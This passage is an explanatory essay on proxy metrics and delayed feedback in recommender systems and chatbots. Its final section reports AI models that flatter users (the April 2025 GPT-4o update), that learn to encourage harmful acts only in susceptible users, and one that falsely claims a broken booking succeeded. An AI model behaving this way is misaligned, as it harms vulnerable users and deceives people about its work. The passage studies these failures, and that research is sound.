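Here x is the book and its potential reader, z is the proxy, such as how far the reader has got after one day, and y is whether the reader finishes within 90 days. The sum runs over all values of z. The function h forecasts the proxy, and new data for it arrive every day. New data for g, which forecasts the outcome from the proxy, take 90 days to arrive, but g applies to every book, so the shop can use what it learned from old titles for a new one.

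Suppose 60% of buyers who read a third of a book on the first day finish it, compared with 10% of other buyers. If 80% of a new book's buyers read a third of it on the first day, the shop can forecast within days that 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50% of all its buyers will finish it.

Mann and colleagues measure the benefit by regret, the extra error a forecaster accumulates compared with the best possible one. Let D be the number of predictions the shop makes before an outcome arrives and N the number of books. In the worst case, each new book is briefly so popular that the next D predictions all concern it. A forecaster that ignores the proxy has to make D predictions about each book before seeing any of that book's outcomes, so its regret can grow with D × N. The split forecaster has to wait for g only once and then needs a little fast feedback on each book, so its regret grows with D + N.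 If D is 1,000 and N is 100, D × N is 100,000 and D + N is 1,100.

These are rates of growth, not counts of errors. The proxy's advantage depends on the order in which the books arrive. If the shop's predictions came in random order from an unchanging catalog, regret would grow with D + N even without a proxy.

The formula also assumes that once the shop knows how far a customer has read, it doesn't matter which book it is. This is the surrogacy assumption again, and a book with a gripping opening and a dull middle violates it.

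| Book | Early readers | Early readers who finish | Others who finish | Forecast | True share who finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 50% | 60% | 10% | 35% | 35% |
| Gripping opening, dull middle | 80% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 18% |

The shop would rank the second book first, although buyers are only about half as likely to finish it. Such errors are systematic, because ranking by this forecast favors books with many early readers, including some that are good only at the beginning. Authors and publishers who worked out what the shop rewarded could also produce more books like that.

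Mann and colleagues add a correction for each book:

p(y|x) = Σ (1 + δ(y|x, z)) g(y|z) h(z|x).

If δ is zero, nothing changes. For the second book, early readers finish a third as often as g predicts, so the correct δ for early readers who finish is −2/3. Their contribution falls from 48% to 16%, and adding the 2% from other readers gives the true 18%. But the shop can learn δ only from outcomes. If it sells 200 copies a day, it will have sold 18,000 before the first 90-day result comes in, and until then the forecast stays near 50%.

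In one experiment, Mann and colleagues predicted whether GitHub projects would receive at least three updates in three weeks, using activity in the first week as the proxy. Partway through, they switched from quiet projects to busy ones. The forecasters that used the proxy recovered about two and a half weeks sooner than the one that did not. The relationship between proxy and outcome also changed at the switch, and the version with the correction handled that change better.

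Another test used data from a real marketplace, where the outcome was whether people kept and used an item for seven days and the proxy was the same measure after two days. When new items arrived daily, both proxy methods beat the forecaster without a proxy. When the mix of items changed slowly, that forecaster beat the uncorrected proxy method and roughly tied with the corrected one.

Both experiments used a schedule of items fixed beforehand, so the forecasts did not affect which items came next. The experiments show that proxies speed up learning and that the correction limits the damage from a poor proxy, but they did not measure how large the errors become when a store uses the forecasts to choose what to promote.

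### Sixty days of podcast listening

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Spotify that uses evidence gathered gradually, before the final outcome is known. Spotify wanted to recommend podcasts that people would still be playing weeks later, and measured success by the number of days they listened to a show in the 60 days after discovering it. An earlier system learned only from discoveries at least 60 days old, and gave all new shows the same default score for lasting appeal.

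The new system estimates each show's average listening on each of the 60 days. It starts from the typical pattern of older shows, including how strongly listening on one day predicts listening on another. As each day's data arrive, a Bayesian filter updates the estimates for that day and all later days, along with their uncertainty.

Suppose older shows averaged 8 days of listening over 60 days, with a standard deviation of 4, and a show's first-week average has a correlation of 0.8 with its 60-day average. If a new show with many listeners is one standard deviation above average after a week, the best estimate of its 60-day average is 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 11.2 days. The first week of data reduces the standard deviation of the error from 4 days to 4 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 2.4 days, or by 40%.

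Spotify also learns only about the shows it recommends. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, in which a system has to try several options to find the best. They use Thompson sampling, which draws a random plausible value for each show from its current estimate and recommends the show with the highest draw. A show with an uncertain estimate sometimes gets a high draw, so the system tries it and learns more about it.

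They define the value of progressive feedback as the information about a show's true average that the incomplete records add to the complete 60-day records. In their model, this equals the logarithm of the ratio of the uncertainty without the incomplete records to the uncertainty with them. For the show above it is ln(4/2.4) = 0.51, so the main term in their upper limit on regret is multiplied by e^(−0.51), or 0.6. The value would be zero, and the system would do no better than waiting, if early listening were unrelated to later listening, while the delay would no longer matter if early listening predicted later listening perfectly.

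Zhang and colleagues simulated the problem with 8.77 million listening records. A system that evaluated shows by whether people came back the next day kept making poor choices even after the 60-day results were in. A system that waited for those results did about as badly for the first 60 days and then improved. The filter, which uses patterns learned from older shows, did only slightly worse than a hypothetical system given all 60 days of results immediately. When Zhang and colleagues replaced those patterns with an uninformative starting point, the filter did no better than waiting, so its speed depends on new shows behaving like older ones.

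Spotify then ran a two-month test in a system serving hundreds of millions of users. Both versions ranked shows on one shelf of the home page by

P(discovery | impression) × E[days of listening | discovery],

and differed only in how they estimated the second factor. A show that 5% of people try and play on 2 days scores 0.10, while one that 3% try and play on 6 days scores 0.18. The live version used the filter's average estimates, without Thompson sampling or any other deliberate exploration.

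| Result per impression, compared with waiting 60 days | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries | Nearly 30% more | Slightly fewer |
| Days of listening within 60 days | Over 50% more | 7% more |
| Minutes of listening within 60 days | Over 50% more | Over 10% more |

Spotify recommended new shows about as often as before, but it chose different ones and showed them to different people. After further tests, it adopted the method for podcast recommendations worldwide.

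This is the strongest evidence in the field that a company can shorten a real delay without relying on a crude proxy. For new shows, if discoveries rose by 30% and days of listening by 50%, then days per discovery rose by only about 15% (1.5/1.3 ≈ 1.15). Most of the gain therefore came from more people trying the shows rather than from people staying with them longer. Across all shows, people made fewer discoveries but stayed with them longer, which is the method's aim.

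The test also measured only continued listening to the recommended show, so its numbers would rise even if people dropped another podcast they enjoyed just as much. Progressive feedback helps only with outcomes that the company eventually records and that earlier signals help predict.

### When a new policy breaks an old surrogate

All these methods start from a relationship between an early signal and a delayed outcome that held while an earlier policy decided what people saw. A new policy that optimizes the early signal changes which items and users produce it, so the relationship may no longer hold. The clickbait ad, the weekly notifications and the book with a gripping opening are examples.

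Amudala's PROXIMA audits a proxy by checking its record in past experiments. Its score is

0.6 × C + 0.2 × DA + 0.2 × (1 − FR).

C is the correlation across experiments between the effect on the proxy and the effect on the outcome, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. DA is the share of experiments in which the two effects have the same sign. FR is how often the effect on the proxy within a group of users, such as the least active fifth, has the opposite sign to the overall long-run effect.

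In 80 simulated experiments based on advertising and short-video data, the best proxies agreed with the long-run metric about whether to launch 98.4% of the time, averaged over the two datasets. But the long-run metric favored launching in 79 of the experiments and those proxies favored it in all 80, so a rule of always launching would have scored the same. The 50 advertising experiments were also random subsets of a single trial, so they are weak evidence of how well a proxy would work for a new kind of change.

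The comparison between groups may be more useful. In the video data, the best proxy gave the wrong direction of effect in 68% of the group results, compared with 13% in the advertising data. Some of this is probably noise, since Amudala did not correct for multiple comparisons. Still, a platform that saw this pattern would have reason to check whether a change that attracts casual users is tiring its regular users.

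An audit of old experiments cannot show what a new policy will do, because that requires observing the outcome under the new policy. Athey and colleagues describe a direct test, which checks whether the treatment still predicts the outcome among people with the same surrogates and background. If it does, the treatment must affect the outcome through some route that the surrogates miss. In the job-training data, the test found large gaps when they used surrogates from only the first three quarters or fewer. But the test needs the long-run outcome, so it can only be run after the wait that the surrogates were meant to avoid.

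| Method | When a broken relationship can show up |
|---|---|
| Surrogate index | When someone measures the outcome in a new long experiment |
| Split forecast without correction | After the outcome delay, and then only partly, because g averages over all items |
| Split forecast with correction | After the outcome delay, item by item (90 days for the ebooks) |
| Spotify's filter | Within days if people stop listening early, otherwise up to 60 days |
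| Long experiment or holdback | After it has run for months or years |

A platform can check an index with a few long experiments, even if fitting the index takes many more. The workshop's participants agreed that a platform cannot validate an index without long experiments. The check can still miss problems, because long experiments rarely include changes that looked bad at the start. With few experiments, a platform may also lack the statistical power to detect that an index has gone wrong.

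A platform can get results more often by overlapping its comparisons. If it starts a new six-month comparison every month, it will get a result every month once the first comparison ends, but each result will be about a policy that is six months old. A ranking formula such as X's can change several times in those six months.

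## How much of the failure was due to delay

If platforms optimized bad proxies because feedback was slow, the harm should have stayed hidden for months, and companies should have changed course once the long-run results came in. Google's ad studies and Facebook's notification test fit this pattern, but other episodes don't. Researchers have offered other explanations: people do things they don't want to do, platforms earn money from the time users spend, and recommenders learn little about content they rarely show. Some object that optimizing for later outcomes could do more harm, because it rewards a platform for changing what its users want.

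### People who scroll longer than they want to

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan argue that even a well-meaning platform can misread its users. They give the example of a host who sees guests empty a bowl of chips and refills it, thinking they want more, when some of them may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. The platform in their model cares only about its users' happiness, but it can observe only how long they stay.

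Each user in the model has a reflective self and an impulsive self. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item, and could get W by doing something else instead. After each item, it wants to continue with probability q. But the impulsive self reacts faster, and with probability p it makes the user go straight on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

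The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once it has had enough, the user stays for as long as the impulsive self is hooked, which adds p/(1 − p) items on average. Each extra item costs W and brings the reflective self nothing. Therefore

expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the expected value is negative, the user stays away altogether. Suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

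| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
| Too moreish | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| More lasting interest | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A platform that sees sessions grow from 10 items to 19 or 20 can't tell from their length whether it has doubled the user's benefit or nearly eliminated it. If only p can change, the feed with the longest sessions gives the user no benefit, and beyond that point users abruptly quit.

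Long sessions can also be bad for users when the content isn't moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to pair headphones with a phone. Several poor videos would make for a longer session than one good video that answered the question. In 2011, YouTube's click-based ranking had the same problem with failed searches.

The model has no delayed outcomes. The platform would make the same mistake even if it had complete records of every session the moment it ended, because session lengths alone don't show whether people wanted to stay that long. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest collecting other data. A platform could ask people how long they had wanted to stay, suggest a break and see how many leave, or count how many people visit at all. Most of this would take days rather than months.

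Delay might matter more in practice than in the model, which assumes that users know how moreish a platform is and decide whether to visit on that basis. Real people may take months to notice that they regret their visits and to quit. If so, a long experiment would reveal some of the harm that doesn't show up in session lengths.

Kleinberg and colleagues also treat the reflective self's wishes as the person's real preferences, which is debatable. Someone who planned to look at Facebook for ten minutes and spent an hour on a friend's wedding photos may be glad they did. The model partly allows for this. If more gripping content is also more valuable, the best feed for the user is somewhat gripping, and engagement and value rise together up to a point.

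### Political tweets that users did not want

If engagement and considered preferences differ, asking people should reveal the gap. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Twitter in February 2023. The study recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten in the person's ranked feed and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they reported the emotions it expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

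The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than the chronological ones, and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility toward political opponents. Among political tweets, 62% of the ranked ones expressed anger, compared with 52% of the chronological ones. Participants also felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets.

Overall, participants wanted the ranked tweets more than the chronological ones by 0.06 standard deviations, a small difference given how many more posts people read on Twitter's ranked feed. But they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations.

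People gave these answers while looking at the tweets, so the gap appeared without any delay. Twitter could have found it in two weeks, as the researchers did. Slow feedback therefore can't explain why the ranking favored political tweets that people would have declined if asked.

The audit is weaker evidence for a conflict between two selves. People might engage with angry tweets to keep an eye on their opponents, and not regret it, but still not want more of them. They might also say they don't want these tweets because that answer sounds more respectable. When Milli and colleagues reordered each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers, anger and hostility fell, but mostly because tweets from the other side dropped out. Hostility toward the person's opponents hardly changed. A feed built on what people say they want could therefore show them less of the other side's views.

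Twitter's ranked feed made readers feel more of every emotion measured, including happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make people happier and less angry, because they assumed that platforms test for retention and that people return to what makes them feel good. If retention did guide Twitter's ranking, it didn't prevent the feed from increasing anger.

### Advertising revenue and targets for time spent

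A company may also know about a problem and leave it alone because fixing it would cost money. The delay explanation predicts that executives lacked evidence of the problem, whereas the incentive explanation predicts that they had it or avoided collecting it. Lawsuits against Meta have made public many internal documents relevant to this question.

Advertisers provided substantially all of Meta's revenue in 2024, and Meta must maintain or increase use of Facebook and Instagram to keep it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order quotes an employee who wrote, "I worry that driving sessions incentivizes us to make our product more addictive." It also quotes a deposition in which Zuckerberg agreed that Meta knew problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.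 The court was deciding whether a suit by 29 states could go to trial, so it had to read the evidence in the states' favor.

Meta also set targets for time spent, and in December 2015 Zuckerberg listed a 12% increase among the company's goals. The Mississippi Attorney General's Office's *Meta suit summary* (2024) says the increase was to happen over three years, while Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) describes it as a goal for 2016. *‘That’s not what we’re trying to do’* (Lee, 2026) reports that in a deposition played to a New Mexico jury, Zuckerberg acknowledged that time spent had been a major goal but said Meta had focused on other metrics since 2017. His account fits the introduction of meaningful social interactions in January 2018.

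Time spent remained part of Meta's plans, however. *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that in a 2022 performance review, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, described his main goal as keeping the app culturally relevant, "as measured by time, and sharing, particularly with teens." Later documents listed "milestones" for daily Instagram use, rising 15% from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026.

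Zuckerberg told a Los Angeles jury in February 2026 that these milestones were not targets for staff and that time was a "proxy" for whether people found Instagram valuable. Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026) quotes his "basic assumption" that people do more of what is valuable to them, which Kleinberg and colleagues reject. When Lanier, the plaintiff's lawyer, asked whether doing something more could also be a sign of addiction, Zuckerberg replied, "I think that that can be true, but I don't think that applies here." If he believed his assumption, Meta could have made the mistake Kleinberg and colleagues describe without intending to exploit anyone.

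Project Mercury, a 2020 study by Meta and the survey firm Nielsen, is harder to explain as an honest mistake. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. School districts allege in court filings that Meta then shut down the research (Insurance Journal, *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege*, 2025). According to TechSpot, Meta attributed the result to negative press about social media. This is a reasonable concern, since participants knew they had stopped using Facebook and may have reported the improvement they expected. But it was a reason to run a better study, and the first one had produced its result after only a week.

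According to RNZ (2025), the filings also allege that Meta blocked tests of safety features it feared would harm growth. If so, Meta lacked some evidence because it chose not to collect it. But plaintiffs' lawyers selected these documents, and both sides can find support in the same material. At the states' trial in Oakland, plaintiffs' lawyers cited an internal survey in which one in five teenagers felt worse after using the apps, while Meta pointed to the 41% who felt positive, as The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* reports.

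Platform employees dispute that revenue drives ranking. Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked on Instagram's policies, write in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* that Instagram's ranking does not aim to keep people on the platform as long as possible. They point out that Instagram uses surveys and refuses to recommend some sensational or misleading posts, no matter how much engagement those posts attract. They argue that a company that wants to last has to look after its users' experience, but concede that relying too much on engagement can favor short-term interests over long-term satisfaction.

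Meta has some evidence that compulsive use drives users away. A 2023 Instagram presentation quoted in the court order called problematic use "a driver of churn" (a reason people leave). Teenagers who said that social media interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. They may have differed from other teenagers in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the interference made them leave. If it did, delay helps explain why Meta was slow to act, because its long-run interests partly match its users' interests. The match is only partial because teenagers who are unhappy but stay still bring in revenue.

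How companies responded to their own long-run results helps separate the two explanations. Google showed fewer ads and Facebook sent fewer notifications after learning that these changes benefited them in the long run. Facebook set the weight of angry reactions to zero when doing so did not reduce activity. But Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend a fix for harmful political content if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions. Platforms thus mostly made corrections that did little harm to their business, as the incentive explanation predicts. The 2018 overhaul of Facebook's feed is a partial exception. Zuckerberg expected it to reduce time on the site, although the company also feared that users would leave without it.

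In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about a month of its 2025 revenue, to settle claims by 47 states, ending the Oakland trial before a verdict. The terms limit use directly, including through a hard cap on children's daily time and an end to push notifications during school hours (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

### Videos the recommender rarely showed

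A recommender learns about people's tastes mainly from their responses to what it shows them. If it rarely shows someone documentaries, it gets little evidence about whether that person would like them, and another year of the same feed won't help. The remedy is exploration, which means showing people items the system would not otherwise have chosen.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a platform that explored by accident. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to get people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips of under 30 seconds telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m., stopping for each user once it had shown them a clip.

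Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the boost raised late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher, while the effect on total use had faded after about six weeks.

Only 18.5% of users in the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. If the boost worked only through the reminders, users who received one because of the boost nearly doubled their late-night use, which is a surprisingly large effect for a single short clip.

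Luo and colleagues attribute it to a feedback loop. The platform had been showing some people too little celebrity content, and their response to the clips revealed this. The recommender then changed their feeds, and the changes remained after the boost ended.

To test this, they measured separately what the platform recommended and what share of its recommendations people watched. Recommendations shifted most toward categories popular with people who already liked celebrity videos, such as games and anime. If the clips had acted as advertisements for celebrities, people's willingness to watch videos in those categories should have risen most. Instead, it rose in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrity content. The boost also had no effect on live-stream viewing, which lies outside the short-video recommender, so people probably hadn't become fonder of the whole app.

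These results support the feedback loop explanation but don't prove it. The share of celebrity videos in people's feeds rose by only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterward, less than the share of games or astrology videos did. Luo and colleagues also predicted the largest changes for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. It is also possible that people who stayed up later watched different things at night, and that the recommender learned from that.

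Even if the explanation is right, a lack of exploration doesn't account for proxy exploitation. The recommender learned more about its users from the campaign, and this increased the late-night viewing that the campaign was meant to reduce. Luo and colleagues didn't measure whether users were glad of the extra time. If users regretted it, better exploration made the problem worse. Delay didn't hide the failure either, because late-night use had already risen in the first week.

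### When a longer horizon rewards changing people

Optimizing for an outcome months away would avoid some short-run mistakes, but it could also reward a recommender for changing people's preferences. Suppose one feed gives a person what they like now, and they rate it 6 out of 10 every day. Another feed pushes political outrage for ten days, which the person rates 4, until they acquire a taste for it and rate the feed 7 from then on. After n days, where n is at least 10, the total ratings are

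6n for the first feed and 40 + 7(n − 10) for the second.

After one day, the feed that serves existing tastes has the higher total, 6 to 4. The totals are equal at 30 days, and after 60 days the outrage feed is ahead, 390 to 360. The person's later ratings are honest, so a survey after two months would not reveal a problem, even if the person would have been appalled at the start to learn what they would later enjoy.

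*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms that change their own future inputs, for example by changing what users like or which users stay. In a simple test, one action gives a higher immediate reward but lowers the reward available at the next step. A learner that maximizes only immediate reward should always choose that action. But some learners designed this way stopped choosing it when an outer training process selected among them by their performance over time. In a simulated recommender, strong versions of this outer process also improved performance partly by changing the users.

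A platform could create the same incentive unintentionally. If it trains each ranking model only on clicks but then keeps the models with the best six-month retention, it may select those that change people in ways that keep them coming back.

Krueger and colleagues propose regularly swapping learners between environments, so that no learner benefits from the changes it has caused. With swapping, the learners passed the test. A real platform could do the equivalent by moving groups of users from one ranking model to another, but it would then lose the long, uninterrupted comparisons that revealed the slow harm from clickbait.

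Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose checking a recommender for such changes before its release. They train a model on past interactions to predict how people's preferences would shift under the new recommender, then penalize the recommender for shifts outside a range considered safe. The safe range might be based on how preferences would shift without the recommender's influence. In their simulations, recommenders trained with this penalty avoided manipulative behavior and still produced engagement.

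The simulations show that the incentive can exist and that a penalty can work when the model of preferences is good. They don't show how much real recommenders change people. A designer also has to decide which changes are safe, and people are glad of many tastes they acquire, such as a love of jazz that began with a few unwelcome recommendations.

Aiming for long-term retention can also affect whom a company tries to recruit. Luciano-Adams reports that a 2018 Meta analysis found that people who joined Facebook at 11 had nearly four times the long-term retention of those who joined at 20. The presentation suggested that Meta should attract future teenage users as "tweens". Zuckerberg said it was misconstrued and might refer to separate services for children under 13. Whatever Meta intended, the finding would give a company that cared only about long-term retention a reason to recruit children.

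### Which explanation fits which episode

| Episode | When evidence was available | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading videos on YouTube, 2011 | Within minutes | YouTube rewarded clicks, including those from failed searches |
| Google's ads, Facebook's clickbait and notifications | After months | Delay |
| Late-night viewing that people regret | By the next morning, if the platform asked | Divided preferences |
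| Unwanted political tweets on Twitter, 2023 | Immediately, if the platform asked | A gap between engagement and stated preferences |
| Facebook's reluctance to extend its fix for political posts, 2020 | Before the decision | Incentives and internal targets |
| Project Mercury, 2020 | After a week | Incentives, if the filings are accurate |
| The sleep reminder, 2022 | Within a week | Missing exploration, though it explains the rise in use and not any harm |

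Delay best explains the failures where people took months to change their habits, by learning to ignore ads or by gradually leaving. In those cases, users' interests and the company's happened to coincide, so a long experiment gave the company a reason to act. Delay explains only part of the failure involving publishers and political parties, whose Facebook posts became more negative. That change took months to develop, but even a years-long experiment that randomized only viewers would have missed it.

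The explanations can also reinforce each other. If compulsive use drives people away only after a year, a company can earn money from it in the meantime and sincerely believe that time spent reflects value. A year-long experiment might correct that belief, but a company that profits from the belief has little reason to run one.

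## Language models trained on immediate user reactions, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, several companies have used immediate user reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a further message, to train chatbots or choose their replies. Some results closely resemble the early failures of recommender systems.

### Longer conversations at Chai

Chai Research runs an app in which people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tried to make its chatbot more engaging. The company trained a reward model on past chats to predict whether the user would keep talking. At each turn the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the app showed the one that the reward model scored highest.

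Chai also tried predicting whether users would accept a reply without pressing the button for a new one. In a 30-day test on new users, it compared three reward models with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
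| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A company that chose its target by conversation length would have picked the one that improved retention least. Some people may have kept typing because a reply missed the point, much as YouTube's viewers kept clicking because they hadn't found the fight. The gap between 12.1% and 24.7% is only about two standard errors, if the paper's margins are standard errors, so it is only suggestive. These are also a company's figures about its own product, and they measure whether people came back, not whether they were glad to.

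### ChatGPT's flattering update, April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. ChatGPT began to flatter people, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

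OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

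For example, suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If OpenAI adds one new signal with 20% of the weight, the candid answer still wins by 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14 points, so testing either signal alone would not reveal a problem. If it adds both at 20% each, the flattering answer wins by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.02 points.

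The update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, and in an A/B test, in which a small random group of users tried it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the model felt off, because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for this kind of flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the user results and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

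Complaints began at once. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should, and that night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Delay could be part of the explanation, since a compliment that pleases someone once may annoy them the hundredth time. But OpenAI published no evidence that the test users had tired of the model. The public noticed the problem within two days of launch. OpenAI's own testers had noticed it before launch, so the company had the information it needed but gave more weight to users'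 approval.

Delay matters more in the cases of some heavy users. OpenAI restored the March version of GPT-4o, which chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged was also too flattering, and GPT-4o remained the default until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, some of which lasted weeks or months. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so waiting longer would not by itself have revealed the pattern.

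Average ratings would have been of little use for detecting harm to a small share of users. After August, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or 560,000 people out of 800 million. The estimate does not measure how many of them ChatGPT had made worse. If an update lowered satisfaction by one standard deviation among that share of users, a company would need about 32 million survey answers from each of two groups to have a good chance of noticing. Some of the people at risk may also have been very satisfied with the chatbot.

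### Hearts and farewells

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on predicted user approval and measured what else changed. The measure of approval was the heart emoji, or "love" reaction, that people can leave on a reply from the Meta AI assistant. About one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions, then trained three versions of a language model that differed only in how much weight they gave to the prediction. All three versions also had rewards for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3.

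| Weight on predicted love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they end a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. Both versions of the model trained on hearts learned this pattern. They asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and the more heavily trained one sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing. Rewarding continued conversation had made chats longer at Chai, but Meta's reward led the model to cut them short.

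The reward model predicted love reactions well. Across ten earlier models, which had not trained on its scores, the average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the love reactions that users gave. It also correctly predicted that the two love-trained versions would get more of these reactions. But love reactions were only weakly linked to useful answers. Han and colleagues found that the score mostly captured a positive tone and was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

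Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them tended to stay. A user whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. If hearts are counted as a share of all messages and the link is causal, the rise from 0.1% to 0.128% during training would increase those odds by only about 0.02%. They suggest optimizing for retention in future, but caution that such slow signals are much harder to model.

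### Choosing text and composing it

A recommender can exploit a proxy only with items that someone else has made. Because a language model writes its own output, training can move it toward whatever earns approval without a producer first having to discover what works.

Chai's system was in between. Its chatbot composed the replies, but the reward model only picked one of four, like a recommender with a very small catalog. To see the difference that training makes, suppose that 0.72% of a model's replies contain "bye" and that such replies always get the highest score. Picking the best of four raises their share to

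1 − (1 − 0.0072)^4 = 2.8%.

If the company only picks replies, the share stays at that level. If it trains the model to imitate the picks, then samples four new replies and picks again, the share rises to 11%, then 37%, then 84%. Han and colleagues trained on the best of four replies over many rounds, but their share rose only to 2.8%. In their training, replies with "bye" were not always picked, the model was also trained toward other goals, and a penalty kept it close to its starting point.

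Writing answers instead of selecting existing items also has advantages. A model can write a better answer than any that exists, and a company can withdraw a bad version for everyone in a day, as OpenAI did. YouTube could change its ranking overnight, but the existing videos and their creators' habits would remain.

A language model can also adapt its text to one person. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what this might lead to, using a second language model to play the users and give thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In one scenario, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most simulated users approved of sound advice, but a few, whom the researchers described as gullible or dependent, approved of being encouraged to do it. Even when only 2% of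 users were like this, the model learned to encourage them while treating everyone else properly.

Targeting raises approval because the model can respond differently to different users. If sensible advice wins approval from 80% of ordinary users and 20% of susceptible ones, and encouragement wins it from 20% and 80% respectively, a model that gives ordinary users advice and susceptible users encouragement wins approval from 80% of each group.

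| Policy | Overall approval if 2% are susceptible |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 21.2% |
| Advise everyone sensibly | 78.8% |
| Encourage only the susceptible | 80.0% |

On a company's dashboard, the move from sensible advice to targeting would look like a small improvement.

The usual remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues added conventional safety data, making it up to 75% of the training set, but this had little effect on the harmful behavior. They also had another model filter out harmful conversations before training. In a flight-booking scenario where the booking tool was broken, the chatbot trained without filtering learned to claim falsely that the booking had gone through. With filtering, it stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of traveling. The manipulative models' scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often changed little.

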